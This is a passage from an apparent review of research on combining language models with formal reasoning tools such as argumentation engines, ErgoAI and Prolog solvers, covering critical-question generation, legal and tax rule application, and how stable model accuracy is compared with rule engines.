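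Another aim is to improve a model's reasoning by having it question itself. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, cite MQArgEng, a 2024 system in which an argumentation engine guides a model's output, as having improved the model's reasoning. Calvo Figueras and Agerri test the more basic ability to write good critical questions, and leave using those questions as a reasoning step to future work.

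Their benchmark uses 220 passages from political debates and online discussions. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled almost 5,000 questions about these passages, and called a question useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the text. Eleven models, all now old, then wrote three questions for each of 34 test passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of 56.7% of its questions rated useful across three automatic scoring methods, and the weakest model reached 41.8%. The scores are slightly too low because a question with no counterpart among the labelled ones counted as useless.

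Many of the weaker questions were generic. Half of those from the two Qwen models followed one of two templates, such as asking what evidence the speaker gives for a claim, which fits almost any text. The models were even worse at recognising a useful question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the human annotators scored 0.54 with each other, but no model's direct labels agreed with the human labels above 0.1. A model that questions itself has to both write useful questions and recognise them, so it may put much of its effort into questions that couldn't change its answer.

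Walton's templates can make up for some of this. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024) found that questions from the templates are mostly about the links between premises, while models' questions tend to be about evidence and the meaning of terms. But someone has to identify the scheme and fill in the blanks, and in that study, people then had to correct 39% of the resulting questions. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes the winning entry in a contest on the same passages. The entry's prompts include the schemes found in each passage with their question templates, and another prompt tells a model to choose the three best questions.

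### Rules and programs as context

LOGicalThought gives the model much more formal material. In one example from Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LOGicalThought*, Alice paid Bob $2,325 in cash in 2018 for walking her dog. The system has to judge the statement that a certain section of US tax law applies to this money unless she paid in cryptocurrency. It works in three stages:

1. The language model selects the relevant subsections and draws a graph of how they relate, including which overrides which. It lists the facts in a fixed format, such as (Alice, paid cash, 2325), and breaks the statement down into questions.
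2. The model translates all this into a program for ErgoAI, a reasoner that handles defeasible rules. The system corrects simple syntax errors, discards whatever still doesn't compile, and runs the questions on the rest.
3. The model receives the graph, the remaining program and any answers from ErgoAI. It then decides whether the statement follows, is false or remains open.

Discarding lines that fail to compile is risky when exceptions matter, because a solver would apply the general rule as though a discarded exception didn't exist. The graph may still show the exception, which gives the model a chance to apply it. But the model isn't given the original statute at the last stage, so it can't recover anything the first stage missed.

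Nananukul and colleagues tested six models on contracts, tax law, clinical trials and the Dungeons & Dragons rulebook. In a pilot, newer models scored 90% to 95% on existing tests of this kind, so the researchers rewrote the statements to include more negations, conditions and exceptions. The four baselines were answering without the document, with the document, with the document and solved examples, and with a chain of thought.

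The paper's abstract gives an improvement of 11.84%, but this is relative to the average of the baselines, one of which never sees the rules. Against the best baseline for each model and test, the reported gain is 4.41%. In the published accuracies, that comes to 2.9 percentage points, and most of it belongs to the two smallest models:

| Model | Average gain over the best baseline, in points |
|---|---|
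| Mistral 7B | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.6 |
| o3-mini | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.6 |

This is a demanding comparison, because nobody knows in advance which baseline will do best. The average gain over chain of thought alone is 4.6 points. But the system scored below a simple baseline in four of the 24 combinations of model and test, and three of those involved o3-mini or DeepSeek R1, which are trained to reason at length before answering.

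Using the graph and the program together raised accuracy over the chain of thought by 4.6 points, compared with 0.2 for the graph alone and 1.2 for the program alone, so most of the gain came from combining them. Perhaps each fills gaps in the other. The gains were smallest on statements with exceptions, where defeasible logic should help most. They reached 5.5% at best, compared with 13.2% for conditional statements, and on exceptions in contracts the system did slightly worse than the best baseline.

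The models' written reasoning also applied rules more often, on average 2.66 times per answer, up from 1.08 with an ordinary chain of thought. Reversing a priority in the program would show whether the verdict depends on those rules. The study has no version in which ErgoAI's answers determine the verdict, so it can't show what the model's judgement added to them.

An and colleagues tried a simpler form of the same idea. They gave a panel of three model judges the rules that ARc had extracted from policy documents. The panel approves an answer only if all three judges agree. Each version covered 1,566 decisions.

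| What the judges read | Correct answers approved | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The document | 29.0% | 26 | 98.3% | 7.9% |
| The rules | 24.7% | 18 | 98.9% | 6.5% |
| Both | 34.2% | 37 | 97.6% | 9.4% |

With the rules in place of the document, the judges approved fewer answers and made fewer mistakes. Some of that improvement came from approving fewer answers, since randomly cutting approvals to the same number would have left about 22 wrong ones. Adding the rules to the document made the judges more lenient, perhaps because more material gives them more ways to justify an approval. Neither version reached the 99% soundness that ARc achieved by letting a solver decide, though ARc also approved far fewer correct answers.

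### Learning to run the procedure

The lack of a solver to make the final decision would matter less if models could carry out the formal procedures reliably themselves. In *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can do this for the grounded labelling, the cautious procedure that resolved the example of Anna's morning. They generated random graphs of 6 to 25 arguments, told the models only which arguments attack which, and counted an answer as correct only if the set of accepted arguments was exactly right.

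GPT-4o, with the procedure explained in its prompt, solved 54% of the graphs. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, solved 31% at first and 97% after training on 60,000 examples with worked solutions.

The worked solutions mattered most on graphs larger than any in the training data. On graphs of 26 to 35 arguments, the trained Qwen model solved 85% when its training examples explained every step, 72% when they gave only the result of each step, and 68% when they gave only the final answer. This suggests that the explanations taught the model something closer to the procedure itself. The models still made errors that a program would not. Sometimes a model added an attack that wasn't in the graph, lost a label it had already assigned, or stopped too early.

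A few lines of ordinary code can solve all of these graphs, so training a model to solve them has little practical value in itself. The training could be useful if the same model also identified the arguments and attacks in a real dispute, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

Sanayei and colleagues used material closer to real disputes. They took argument graphs of 19 online debates and of the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*, removed all the links, and gave four models from 2024 only the arguments, in order. They asked the models to rank the arguments by strength and, for comparison, computed a ranking from each full graph with QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD, giving every argument a base score of 0.5.

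A plain prompt scored 0.11 on both sets, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised the score to 0.46 for the online debates and 0.35 for the play. With that prompt, the models scored 0.43 on the play's shortest act, which has 11 arguments, and 0.33 and 0.28 on the two longer acts.

These low scores don't necessarily mean that the models judged badly. When base scores are equal, QuAD ignores the arguments' content. A trivial remark that nobody answers keeps its score of 0.5, while a powerful argument with one unanswered attacker drops to 0.25. The prompt listed logical strength as a criterion alongside attacks and supports, so a sensible reader following it would also depart from QuAD's ranking. Sanayei and colleagues defend the choice of QuAD by citing earlier research in which its underlying principles matched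 people's judgements. Their results are better evidence that a model's ranking can't replace a gradual semantics than that the ranking is wrong.

### The same model with and without a solver

Tax law suits this comparison because the correct amount is seldom a matter of opinion. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on a set of cases in two ways. In one, the model read the statutes and answered directly. In the other, it only translated the facts into Prolog, a logic programming language, and a Prolog program applied hand-coded rules.

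The solver helped every model when the task was to compute the exact tax. It raised GPT-4o from 10% to 82% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 55% to 85%, but Gemini 3 Pro only from 81% to 88% and GPT-5.1 from 82% to 83%. On these published cases, the gain mostly shrinks as models improve, although GPT-5.2 still gained 15 points.

The models may have seen the published cases during training, so Kordjamshidi and colleagues also changed the numbers in both the statutes and the cases:

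| Model | Original: alone | Original: with Prolog | Changed: alone | Changed: with Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 82% | 15% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 83% | 54% | 84% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 83% | 74% | 89% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82% | 83% | 66% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 88% | 62% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 88% | 73% | 81% |

For most of the stronger models, the solver's advantage grew again, from 3 points to 15 for GPT-5 and from 13 to 30 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kordjamshidi and colleagues attribute much of the models' success on the original cases to memorisation. They tested for it with a quiz that asked each model to pick a case's original wording from a set of close paraphrases. Gemini 3 Pro was far more reliable at this than any other model, yet it lost only 8 points on the changed cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did much worse on the quiz, lost 16. Memorisation is therefore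 unlikely to be the whole explanation. The new numbers may be more awkward to calculate with.

The solver also had a large advantage in this test. Experts had already translated the statutes into Prolog, and the same rules produced the answer key for the changed cases. Only errors in translating the facts could make the solver's answers wrong. A system that had to formalise the tax code itself would do worse.

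On questions that need no arithmetic, such as whether someone counts as a dependent, the solver lowered every model's accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro answered 92% of them correctly alone and 80% with Prolog. The solver has little to calculate in these cases, and translating them into code tends to lose information. These figures give no reason to let a program decide who is a dependent, though it makes sense to let one calculate the tax.

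This study didn't test a version in which the model reads the formal rules and then decides. The contract study by Wang and colleagues did, and the strongest model gained by far the most from its formulas. In LOGicalThought, however, the weakest models gained the most. Each model in both studies wrote its own formal material. A stronger model needs less help but also writes better formulas, so model strength alone doesn't predict how much a model will gain.

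*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) examines nested exceptions, where one condition lifts a requirement unless a second condition applies. It compares language models with a rule engine made by Aethis, where all three researchers work. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 cases about an invented spacecraft regulation. The researchers repeated the seven failed cases ten times each, and the model was wrong all 70 times.

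They then tried to fix this by telling the model in the prompt to consider each exemption separately. Wrong refusals fell from seven to four, but the model wrongly approved 20 cases, and its accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. A solver can't overapply an instruction in this way, because a rule about exemptions affects only the cases that meet its conditions.

By April, the original problem had almost disappeared. Under the same name and with no announced change, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong on only 1.5% of the spacecraft cases. GPT-5.4's score rose from 96.6% to 100% on a set of insurance cases. The rule engine scored 100% throughout, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy because the benchmark's answers come from the same formal rules. A more informative comparison used 949 cases from LegalBench, an independent collection of legal tasks. The engine was more accurate than all three leading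 models tested, by up to 41 points on some tasks with several conditions, though part of its lead over GPT-5.4 came from that model's sensitivity to prompt format.

Simpson and colleagues conclude that the strongest reason to let a solver decide is stability. A model's accuracy can change without notice, possibly for the worse, whereas a solver applies the same rules in the same way until somebody edits them. This holds only once the facts are in the solver's format. If a language model extracts them from an applicant's letter, an unannounced update to that model can still change the outcome, so a company would have to retest the extraction step as often as it would retest a model that decides alone.
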